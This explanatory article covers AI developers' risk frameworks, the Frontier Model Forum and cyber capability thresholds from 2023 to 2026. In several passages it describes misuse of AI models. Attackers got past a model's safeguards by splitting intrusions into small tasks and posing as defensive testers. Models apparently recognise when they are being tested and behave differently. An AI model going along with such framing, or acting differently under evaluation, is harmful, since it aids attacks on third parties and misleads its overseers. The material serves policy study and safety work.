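# Shared risk assessment among AI developers: company risk frameworks and industry coalitions, 2023 to 2026

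## What company risk frameworks and industry coalitions are

A company risk framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will handle the worst harms its most advanced models could cause. The developer names the abilities it considers dangerous, describes how it will test for them, and commits to protective measures if a model has them. Companies use several names for these documents, including frontier safety framework, preparedness framework and responsible scaling policy. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but a few jurisdictions now require large developers to publish one.

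An industry coalition is a body through which competing developers work on such risks together. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023, whose members in mid-2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum works on best practices and standards, supports research on safety and security, and helps companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It does not lobby. Its members fund it and their representatives sit on its operating board, so in its reports the industry is describing itself.

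### Frontier models and who sees them first

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model (one that can write, program, reason and do many other tasks) at or near the highest capability reached so far. When deciding membership, the Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities. The Forum deliberately made this definition broad enough for a company somewhat behind the leader to qualify.

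Legislators mostly classify models by the amount of computation used to train them. European Union law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Epoch AI, a research group, counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above the European threshold by June 2025.

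Few companies can afford to build state-of-the-art AI models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. This expense prevents outside scientists from checking a developer's results by training a copy of the model. Leading companies also run internal systems that are stronger than anything they sell, and they often keep their training data and internal test results private.

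After a model has learned to do something dangerous and before the public can use it, only the developer's staff and the people they invite in can notice the danger. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models before release, but Rijo notes that they do so by agreement with the companies.

### The five steps of a framework

Frameworks differ in layout and vocabulary but follow the same five steps: name a harm, state a capability threshold, test whether the model reaches it, apply safeguards, and decide on release. To illustrate with an invented company, model and figures, suppose a developer has just trained a model that programs unusually well.

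Company risk frameworks leave out most of the things that can go wrong with AI. In its June 2025 report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum says a risk belongs in them only if the model adds to existing danger, the damage would be very large, there is a credible path to it, and it would come too fast or be too permanent to repair afterwards. There is no agreed figure for "very large", but the Forum refers to severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its members broadly agree on three areas of concern: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act or improve themselves beyond human control.

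The invented company picks a cyberattack in which a criminal gang of modest skill breaks into several electricity distributors and wipes the machines controlling the grid. Its security staff work through the attack stage by stage to find where such gangs usually fail, and decide it is the move from an ordinary office computer to control of the whole network.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company must test further, strengthen its protections or restrict release. Ideally the company writes it down before it has results to argue about. In this example, a model reaches the threshold if it enables someone with basic programming skills to take over a fully patched corporate network, which that person could not do with only a search engine and existing hacking tools.

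The last clause refers to *uplift*, the extra ability a model gives a person over what that person could do with other available tools. If free software already does the job, a model that does it equally well adds no uplift, even if its output looks alarming. Most developers' cyber thresholds concern either uplift to unskilled attackers or attacks that a model carries out by itself from start to finish. Many also mention *zero-days*, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. Updates protect a well-run network against attackers who know only published flaws, but there is no update to install against a zero-day.

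**Testing.** The company now runs a capability assessment, a set of tests whose results experts interpret. It gives the model written questions on computer security, then capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Next, it tests the model on a cyber range, a simulated company network. Finally, 60 volunteers with basic programming skills attack a copy of the range, half with the model's help and half without.

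The model fails all ten of its first attempts on the range. The testers then give it hacking software, let it work for longer and remove its training to refuse, and it takes over the network in three runs out of ten. Among the volunteers, 12 of the 30 who have the model succeed, compared with two of the 30 who do not. The testers' extra effort is called *elicitation*, the work of drawing out the most a model can do. An assessment with weak elicitation underestimates what a patient attacker could do with the model.

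Even good tests can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report on cyber risk notes that a model can look more dangerous than it is if it saw the solutions to public puzzles during training, or if the cyber range used to test it has no defenders. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which may hide a real ability. The Forum advises companies to judge from several kinds of evidence together, but says it is still unclear which combination is enough. The invented company finds a large difference between its two groups of volunteers and concludes that the model has crossed the threshold.

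A company applies *safeguards*, which are measures that lower the risk from a capable model. It trains the model to refuse requests for help with attacks, uses a smaller program called a classifier to screen users' requests and the model's answers, and monitors accounts for suspicious patterns over time. It also protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without these controls.

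Companies layer safeguards because each one fails in known ways. Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves the underlying ability in place. A classifier that checks one request at a time can miss an attack that a user has split into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such an attack by a group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group split its intrusions into small technical tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. The invented company therefore hires outside specialists to attack its safeguards. They get through in a week using the same method, and the company extends its monitoring across whole sessions before it tests again.

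After assessing whether a model could enable severe harm without safeguards, the company must decide whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is acceptable. It can then release the model, limit it to selected users, hold it back or stop developing it. In its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Amazon says of a model that has reached a critical threshold: "we will not deploy the model until we have implemented appropriate safeguards."

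The invented company chooses staged access. It first gives the model to the security teams of 40 electricity and software firms, who use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and releases a more restricted version to the public two months later. Withholding the model altogether would also have had a drawback, because defenders can use it to find flaws just as well as attackers can.

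Bengio and colleagues call promises of this kind "if-then commitments", meaning that the developer will take a stated action if a model reaches a stated ability. The ability is fairly concrete, but the action is defined with words like "appropriate". Bengio and colleagues also find no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. Much depends on who inside the company makes that judgement and whether anyone outside reviews it, which is presumably why the Frontier Model Forum lists governance, including third-party assessment, as a core element of a framework.

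### Four kinds of threshold

The invented company drew its line at an ability, but it had other choices.

| Threshold | What the developer measures | A possible line in the electricity case |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Arithmetic used in training | Training took more than 10^26 operations |
| Capability | What the model can do | A novice with the model can take over a fully patched network |
| Risk | Likelihood and size of the harm | Release adds more than a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion loss |
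| Outcome | How far the model advances a defined scenario | The model supplies a step that the gang planning the blackout could not otherwise complete |

Compute is the easiest of the four to measure, and a developer can know roughly where a model will fall before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds warns that better algorithms may produce a risky model with less computation than expected, and that a strict compute threshold also flags many large but harmless models for testing. Developers can now improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, and a count of training operations does not include that computation.

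At the other extreme, a risk threshold refers directly to what people care about, the chance of a disaster and its size. Aviation regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long flight records and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted attacks on power grids, and attackers change their methods in response to defences. A developer could defend almost any estimate above or below the 1-in-10,000 figure in the table, even though the figure looks precise. The Forum also thinks the question of who chooses the acceptable number needs discussion well beyond the companies.

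Capability thresholds fall between these two and are now the most common kind in company frameworks. A developer can test whether a model completes an attack on a cyber range without first estimating how many criminals will try one. But these thresholds don't account for context, and the same ability poses a different risk in a closely monitored online service than in a model that anyone can download. Their wording is also loose. In its February 2026 report, the Frontier Model Forum says members describe uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and each developer must decide for itself what the word means. Two companies could look at the invented trial, with its 12 successes against two, and reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

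Outcome thresholds are based on how much a model increases the likelihood of a specific disaster. This ties the test to actual harm and avoids treating every ability with a peaceful use as a threat. But the threshold is only as good as the scenarios behind it, which will leave out any attack that nobody imagined. The Forum says that comprehensive and realistic scenarios are hard to define and test.

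Given these trade-offs, the Forum suggests that developers first use a compute threshold to identify models that might need attention, then compare each one with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have materially changed. This would save effort on models that are clearly no advance, but it would not determine how much uplift is too much.

### Why one company's assessment is not enough

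Even if the invented company does everything well, its assessment covers only one model. The harm the company fears would fall mainly on people who never dealt with it, such as the electricity distributors' customers, who had no say in the release. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, because a company that does not bear the full cost of an accident has too little reason to spend money on preventing one. A careless rival's mistakes can also harm a careful developer's customers.

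Attackers use models from more than one company, so a refusal from one model may only delay them until they try another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly disrupting groups that appeared to use several models. One influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' systems. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group that stole access keys for several providers' models by tricking an AI vendor's testing system into revealing them.

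Each developer sees only its own part of such a campaign. In its report on the 2025 espionage case, which involved roughly 30 targets, Anthropic said it could see only how its own model, Claude, was used. It thought attackers were probably using other leading models in similar ways, which is a reasonable guess, but it could not check this without its competitors' records. These company reports are also selective. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable it found, not as typical misuse, so the reports show that attackers combine models but not how often they do so.

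Risk can also build up across companies that each behave acceptably. Many developers assess how much risk their model adds to what is already available. Several models may then each add a little risk, so that the total grows without any one of them crossing a threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep."

### Four kinds of joint activity

Developers who want to deal with these problems together can do so in four ways, which demand different things of them.

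*Exchanging information* means that companies tell one another about threats and weaknesses but still make their own decisions. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to do this in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws in models, threats to them, and worrying capabilities. A typical item would be a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. When one company reports a jailbreak, others can check their own models for the same weakness.

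*Testing together* goes further because participants must give each other access to a model, or at least to their test methods. The British and American government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, which illustrates the idea, although they are not rival companies. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still listed shared methods for red-teaming (having experts attack a model to find its weaknesses) and common benchmarks as work to be done.

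*Setting common standards* means agreeing on how to define, measure and report a risk, so that one company's "high" can be compared with another's. Such standards are needed because companies test their models differently. Of the nine cyber benchmarks that the Frontier Model Forum lists as cited by its members, seven are used by only one member and none by all six. Elicitation methods also vary, so even two scores on the same test may not be comparable. The Forum argues that more uniform practice would give outsiders clear expectations and let them compare companies' assurances about their models.

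*Agreeing on conduct* means that companies promise to do, or not do, something. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries voluntarily committed to publish risk frameworks and to manage risk throughout the development and release of their models. Each developer could still set its own thresholds and release dates. Promising to delay a model would be a much bigger commitment, since a company that waits may lose customers to one that does not.

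## 2023 and 2024: the first frameworks and the Frontier Model Forum

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary promises to President Biden's administration. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They would also protect unreleased model weights from thieves and insiders, report publicly on their systems' abilities and limits, and share information about risks, including attempts to get around safeguards, across the industry and with governments.

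None of the seven companies promised a specific response if a test went badly. The commitments set no capability level at which a company would have to delay a release, and no penalty for breaking them. The administration called them a step towards responsible AI, and said it was also preparing an executive order and would seek legislation.

### The Frontier Model Forum opens

Five days later, four of the seven companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded the Frontier Model Forum. In the launch announcement (Anthropic, 2023), they gave it three tasks for its first year: identify best practices, support safety research, starting with a public library of tests and benchmarks, and set up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about risks. The last task took longest, and members signed an agreement on sharing only in March 2025. The founders also listed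 a fourth objective, AI applications for problems such as climate change and cancer detection, but left it out of the first year's work.

These four companies had already dealt with the government together. The President and Vice President met their chief executives in May 2023, and the companies then asked the White House for a further meeting on cybersecurity threats.

At launch, the founders defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this would have limited membership to a company about to surpass all others, and the Forum later loosened the definition. Members also had to show a strong commitment to safety and take part in joint projects. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to *Publications*, the Forum's dated list of its output.

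The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Such bodies may lobby, and many exist mainly to do so. On launch day, a *Fortune* report, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023), called the Forum possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum instead adopted a policy against lobbying. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, repeated this to a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 and said he would not advocate specific measures. His testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), nevertheless advised policymakers to build on existing information-sharing channels instead of creating new ones. The Forum has also sent at least five written comments to American government bodies since 2024, so although it may not ask for particular laws, it does try to influence how officials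 think about its members' business.

The Frontier Model Forum's founders had promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds to guide its priorities. In 2024 the Forum still described this board on its website as a future plan. In a later version of the page, the Forum mentions only the executive director and the members' operating board, so outsiders have no visible seat.

The Forum also funds research through its AI Safety Fund, which began its first round of grants in April 2024. A round in June 2025 funded work on risks involving both AI and biology, and the Forum announced more recipients that December. Meserole testified that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations in AI security by June 2026. That amount is useful to an academic laboratory but is a small fraction of the cost of training one state-of-the-art model.

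### The if-then idea

A promise to test a model is of limited use if nobody has decided how to respond to the results. To address this, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, proposed responsible scaling policies in 2023. "Scaling" means making AI systems more capable, usually by training them with more computation. The centre's testing team, ARC Evals, is now the independent organisation METR.

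METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared that September, after the team had spent some time advising companies. METR wanted each developer to state which test results would mean it was unsafe to continue, which protections it would need, and how it would catch early signs of danger. It also wanted developers to be prepared to pause if their protections fell behind what was needed, and to let outsiders check whether they were keeping their commitments.

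Such a policy appealed partly because people could support it while disagreeing about how soon AI would become dangerous. Someone who expected dangerous models within a year could expect strong safeguards in that time, while a sceptic who thought such models were decades away would be committing to little more than some tests. However, METR did not think voluntary policies would be enough and described them as practice for regulation. In October 2023 it reworded its page because some readers worried that METR would appear to regard these policies as a good substitute for regulation.

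Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, later worked through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The "if", or tripwire, is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or keep the model.

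Finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire is much harder. Researchers can't run the ideal experiment, in which people without expertise would try to build and release a real weapon, some with the model and some without. They could instead give volunteers laboratory tasks that use a harmless substitute, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat service to learn at which steps advice helps most. Both methods take time and money, so in 2024 most testers used simpler tests, such as sets of questions about biology or chemistry.

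A model that cannot answer the basic biology questions in these sets is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons. But developers learn little about how close the danger is when a model answers them all, because it may still be unable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. Karnofsky proposed leaving a margin, so that the safeguards become due when tests suggest the tripwire is near.

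### The first three frameworks

Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, thanking ARC Evals for substantial advice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 17 May 2024. All three companies used "effective compute", a measure of training computation that counts better methods as additional computation, to decide when to test again.

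| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Misuse, above all for biological weapons; models that act and copy themselves without human help | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine-learning research |
| Levels | AI Safety Levels 1 to 3, with higher levels left for later | Low, medium, high and critical for each risk | Seven "critical capability levels" across the four risks |
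| When to test again | At every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | At any rise of more than twofold, or after a major breakthrough | At every sixfold rise, and every three months of further fine-tuning |
| When to stop | Pause training or delay release if the safeguards for the next level are not ready | After safeguards, release only at medium or below and develop further only at high or below | Put release or development on hold, or add further checks, if safeguards are not ready |

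Anthropic modeled its levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A chess program would be at level 1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, because it sometimes gave weapons-related information that was hard to find elsewhere but too unreliable to be of much use. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself. By "catastrophic" Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

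A model in training could pass a danger threshold between two rounds of tests. Anthropic therefore aimed to make its tests trigger early, at a sixth of the effective compute at which it feared a model would become dangerous. A model that just missed triggering the tests in one round would have four times the effective compute by the next. It would then trigger them while still a factor of about 1.5 below the feared level, so training could continue while staff finished the tests. This approach assumes that dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute. Anthropic also admitted that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a model can do.

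If a model triggered the tests before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic would wait to resume training until it had defined that level and put the necessary security measures in place. If the model had already reached that level, the company would immediately lock down the weights, and its executives would consider deleting them. But if Anthropic concluded that its tests had been too cautious, it could write new ones, update the policy and continue training. The board had to approve any such change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, but the company would still be judging the results of its own tests.

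OpenAI scored each model twice, before and after safeguards. On its cybersecurity scale, a "medium" model might more than double the speed of a skilled attacker on important tasks. A "high" model could develop valuable attacks on well-protected systems without human help, and a "critical" model could develop zero-day exploits of every severity in all software projects, also without human help. The release rule applied to the second score, so OpenAI could still release a model with a "high" ability if safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "medium". It suggested restricting the model to trusted users as one safeguard, which was an early form of staged access.

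OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, would make the final decision. A safety advisory group would make recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership appointed its members and could act without it. The board could overrule the leadership. OpenAI also promised independent audits of its test results, although one of its example scenarios included the condition that "qualified and effective auditors can be found".

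Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, acknowledged how little anyone knew, saying in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), "We really need to have science". In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework and thought it better than expected, but found it vague in several places and its "critical" thresholds too high. If a company's highest threshold is too high, it may discover the danger only after it has trained the model.

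Google DeepMind's framework was the most tentative. It had two cyber thresholds, one for a model that fully automates attacks on poorly defended organisations and one for a model that enables an amateur to carry out severe attacks, for example on critical infrastructure. The company also described five levels of security for model weights and four levels of protection for models in use, but did not say which of these each threshold required. Karnofsky noted in the Carnegie Endowment paper that this left the choice to the company case by case, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had tied safeguards to risk levels. Google DeepMind said it would match protections to thresholds later.

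DeepMind's staff did not think the matter was urgent. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that current models did not yet pose these risks and that the company aimed to have the framework fully in place by early 2025. They also warned that safeguards could slow innovation and reduce access to useful capabilities. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, noted that the whole document was six pages long.

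### Fixing the line in advance and stopping alone

All three companies believed they could define dangerous levels of ability before a model reached them, but they were less sure that they had set those levels correctly. OpenAI called its levels speculative. Anthropic defined only the next level up and promised to define level 4 before it first trained a level 3 model, a method it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". This was a reasonable way to begin, but a company might end up writing its next limits while under pressure to train the model those limits would restrict.

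Companies also said they would stop even if their competitors did not. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to a British government proposal, stressed that the company was adopting its policy unilaterally. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. In a footnote to the policy, the company said it would measure the risk from its own models against a world without other advanced AI. Otherwise, each company could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one, and all of them could lower their standards together.

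In announcing the policy, Anthropic hoped that competition might lead to a "race to the top", in which a company that wanted to train a stronger model would first have to solve the safety problems blocking it. That depends on most leading developers adopting similar limits, since a company that adopted them alone might fall behind.

METR saw this problem in 2023 and suggested an escape clause. If other developers' progress posed an unacceptable risk, and a company had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation, it might in some cases continue development. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic wrote a much narrower exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and said it would act only in consultation with governments. Competition from an ordinary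 commercial rival would not have qualified. OpenAI's first framework had no exception for competitors. By early 2026, leading developers were retreating from the promise to stop even if others did not.

### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured promises from sixteen organisations to do what a few companies had already done. The signatories of these Frontier AI Safety Commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) highlighted the signatories from China and the United Arab Emirates, which no earlier set of company promises on frontier AI had included.

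Signatories of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also promised to explain how they chose these thresholds, give examples, and take advice from trusted parties such as their home governments. They would continue to develop or release a model only if they judged that the remaining risk was below the threshold. If no safeguard could bring the risk that low, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

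This went well beyond the White House promises because it set out what had to follow a bad result. But each company would choose its own threshold and decide for itself whether it had crossed that threshold. Companies could base thresholds on a model's abilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use it. They could withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, though they agreed to share more with trusted parties such as governments.

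Supporters at the time saw these gaps and expected others to fill them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would have to accompany it. Yi Zeng, who directs a centre for long-term AI in China, wanted thresholds that worked across companies and countries. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at the end of the summit to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons.

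The signatories had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their frameworks. On 22 April 2025, about two months after the deadline, the Frontier Model Forum counted 12 major developers that had done so, including all six of its own members. Ten of the 12 were among the original 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and NVIDIA, had not signed at Seoul in May 2024. The six signatories missing from the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, China's only signatory, whose presence had made the agreement look global.

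## 2025: how developers define a dangerous level of cyber capability

At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, but each could choose its own. In *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, compares the frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind issued between April and September 2025. These companies worried about much the same cyberattacks but set different thresholds for them.

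The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the cyber thresholds that the Forum's six members had in February 2026. The table below paraphrases them. A "hardened" target is one whose owners have worked to remove its known weaknesses.

| Company | What a model at the threshold could do | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled attacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating their use | Help to people |
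| Anthropic | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by combining zero-days, writing complex malware or running large intrusions that are hard to detect | Help to people or automation |
| Google DeepMind | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Help to people |
| Meta | Produce one of three outcomes: automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network; automated discovery and reliable use of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them; widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | Automation, and fraud |
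| Microsoft | *Low:* gather public information. *Medium:* partly automate simple tasks, such as choosing phishing targets, for a low-skilled attacker. *High:* meaningfully help someone of low to medium skill to carry out highly disruptive attacks, including on critical infrastructure. *Critical:* meaningfully help a low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws, or enable well-resourced experts to beat hardened targets with new methods | Help to people |
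| OpenAI | *High:* remove a bottleneck to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. *Critical:* find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal alone | Automation |

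### Help for novices and attacks without people

The Forum sees an emerging consensus on two tests: whether a model gives people with little expertise enough help to carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish by itself. Skilled attackers are scarce, so a model that replaced their skill would let many more people attempt serious attacks. Copies of an autonomous model could also attack many targets at once without a break, whereas a human crew needs rest and can work on only a few.

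The six members' definitions differ more than "consensus" suggests. They agree fairly well on which capabilities to worry about, but much less on what level is dangerous. Microsoft's levels all concern help to people. OpenAI's levels and Meta's first two outcomes concern automation, and none of these mentions novices. Amazon describes an attacker who already has some training. Anthropic covers both help and automation but doesn't say how skilled the attacker is. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had one threshold for full automation and another for helping amateurs, but the single threshold the Forum now lists for the company mentions neither.

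Five of the six companies, all but Google DeepMind, mention the discovery of new flaws in their definitions. The Forum considers finding new flaws a notable advance over exploiting known ones.

Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also refer to well-protected targets. This keeps a company from classing a model as dangerous when it can break only into neglected systems, which existing tools can do. But many organisations that people depend on have neglected systems, and a model could do great damage by attacking those alone. The Forum also finds little agreement on which protections count as best practice.

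The remaining marker is the absence of human help, and companies have to decide how much help an attack can involve before it no longer counts as unaided. A person might only choose the target, or might approve every command. At its Critical level, OpenAI allows the model "only a high level desired goal", which is clearer than most other definitions.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

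### Changes to the thresholds

OpenAI had lowered its Critical threshold by 2025. The 2023 definition referred to zero-day exploits in all software projects, while the later version requires them only for "many" hardened critical systems.

At least four of the six companies have revised or added to their frameworks since the Forum published its report on 13 February 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy eleven days later. In version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, the table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage important work, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. This may be because Anthropic reserves the word "catastrophic" in this policy for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

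Anthropic still assesses cyber risk, but now does so under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet California's requirements. Anthropic says this framework sets out tiers of capability for cyber offence and other risks. The cyber tiers are not in the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company describes as its voluntary view of best practice, including where that goes beyond the law.

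In Meta's 2025 framework, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the company's threat scenarios. The 2026 version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, changed this to whether the model would "substantially contribute". Under the old wording, Meta could have argued that a model was below the threshold because an attacker could get the same help from a rival's model or a hired specialist. That argument is much weaker now. "Substantially" still needs interpretation, but more models should meet the new test.

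In April, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that appear below its critical levels. The company set them for weapons of mass destruction, AI research and misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions), but not for cyber. It says it may add more levels.

In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and Europe. It has three cyber tiers. Tier 3 repeats the Critical definition almost word for word. Tier 2 contains most of the High definition but adds that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", so what had been a test of automation now also includes help to people. The Preparedness Framework remained in use, but in August OpenAI said it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to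 rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### From a threat model to a threshold

Developers develop these definitions through threat modelling, a method from computer security and national defence for working out who might cause a given harm and how. Google DeepMind first identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines a critical level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need for one of these paths. Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, holds workshops with experts to find scenarios that could produce it, and identifies the abilities that would make each scenario possible.

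The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers specify the attacker's skills and resources, the target and its weaknesses, and the steps of the attack. Security specialists already catalogue such steps. The Cyber Kill Chain, for example, divides an attack into successive stages, and MITRE ATT&CK lists the techniques that real attackers use. Developers can also study past disasters such as NotPetya, destructive malware that spread worldwide in 2017.

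In an invented example, five extortionists who can run downloaded hacking tools but cannot write their own want to shut down a water utility serving 400,000 people. The utility keeps its office computers up to date. Its pumps and chemical dosing run on a separate network, connected to the office network only through a maintenance server with no publicly known flaws. The table shows the gang's chance of completing each stage of the attack once it reaches that stage.

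| Stage | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Find staff names and identify the utility's software | 90% | 90% |
| Get into an office computer by phishing | 50% | 60% |
| Cross through the maintenance server to the control network | 1% | 30% |
| Shut down the pumps before operators can intervene | 20% | 40% |

The gang has to complete every stage, so its overall chance of success is the four figures multiplied together. That is 0.09% (about 1 in 1,100) without the model and about 6.5% (1 in 15) with it.

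Most of this increase comes from the maintenance server, which had been the gang's main obstacle. A model that made phishing succeed every time but helped with nothing else would raise the overall chance only to 0.18%, though its phishing messages might look far more alarming in a demonstration. The Forum therefore advises developers to look for such bottlenecks and concentrate their safeguards there. In this case, a sensible threshold would be a model's ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in well-maintained industrial software for someone who could not do so alone.

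The developer can then design a test for that ability. Google DeepMind also sets an "alert threshold" intended to show when a model may reach the critical level before its next full assessment.

Real threat models are much less certain than the table. Nobody can estimate the chance of getting through a given maintenance server to within a factor of ten, and an attacker who can't get through it might bribe an employee instead. Removing one bottleneck also creates another. Once the gang in the example can reach the pumps, the need to shut them down before operators notice becomes a much more important obstacle. The Forum tells companies to keep updating their threat models as attackers change their methods. A threshold based on last year's bottleneck may no longer be the right one.

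### The same model under three frameworks

Suppose a developer has two models, the Assistant and the Operator. In three attempts out of ten, the Assistant finds the flaw in the maintenance server and writes the code to exploit it, but the gang has to direct it and carry out the rest of the attack. The Operator carries out the whole attack itself once the gang tells it to shut down the water supply. The definitions in the Forum's report would classify the two models roughly as follows.

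| | The Assistant | The Operator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | High, or Critical if the utility counts as "hardened" and the strategy as new |
| Microsoft | High or Critical | Critical |
| Meta | Probably none of its outcomes | Automated takeover of a well-protected network |

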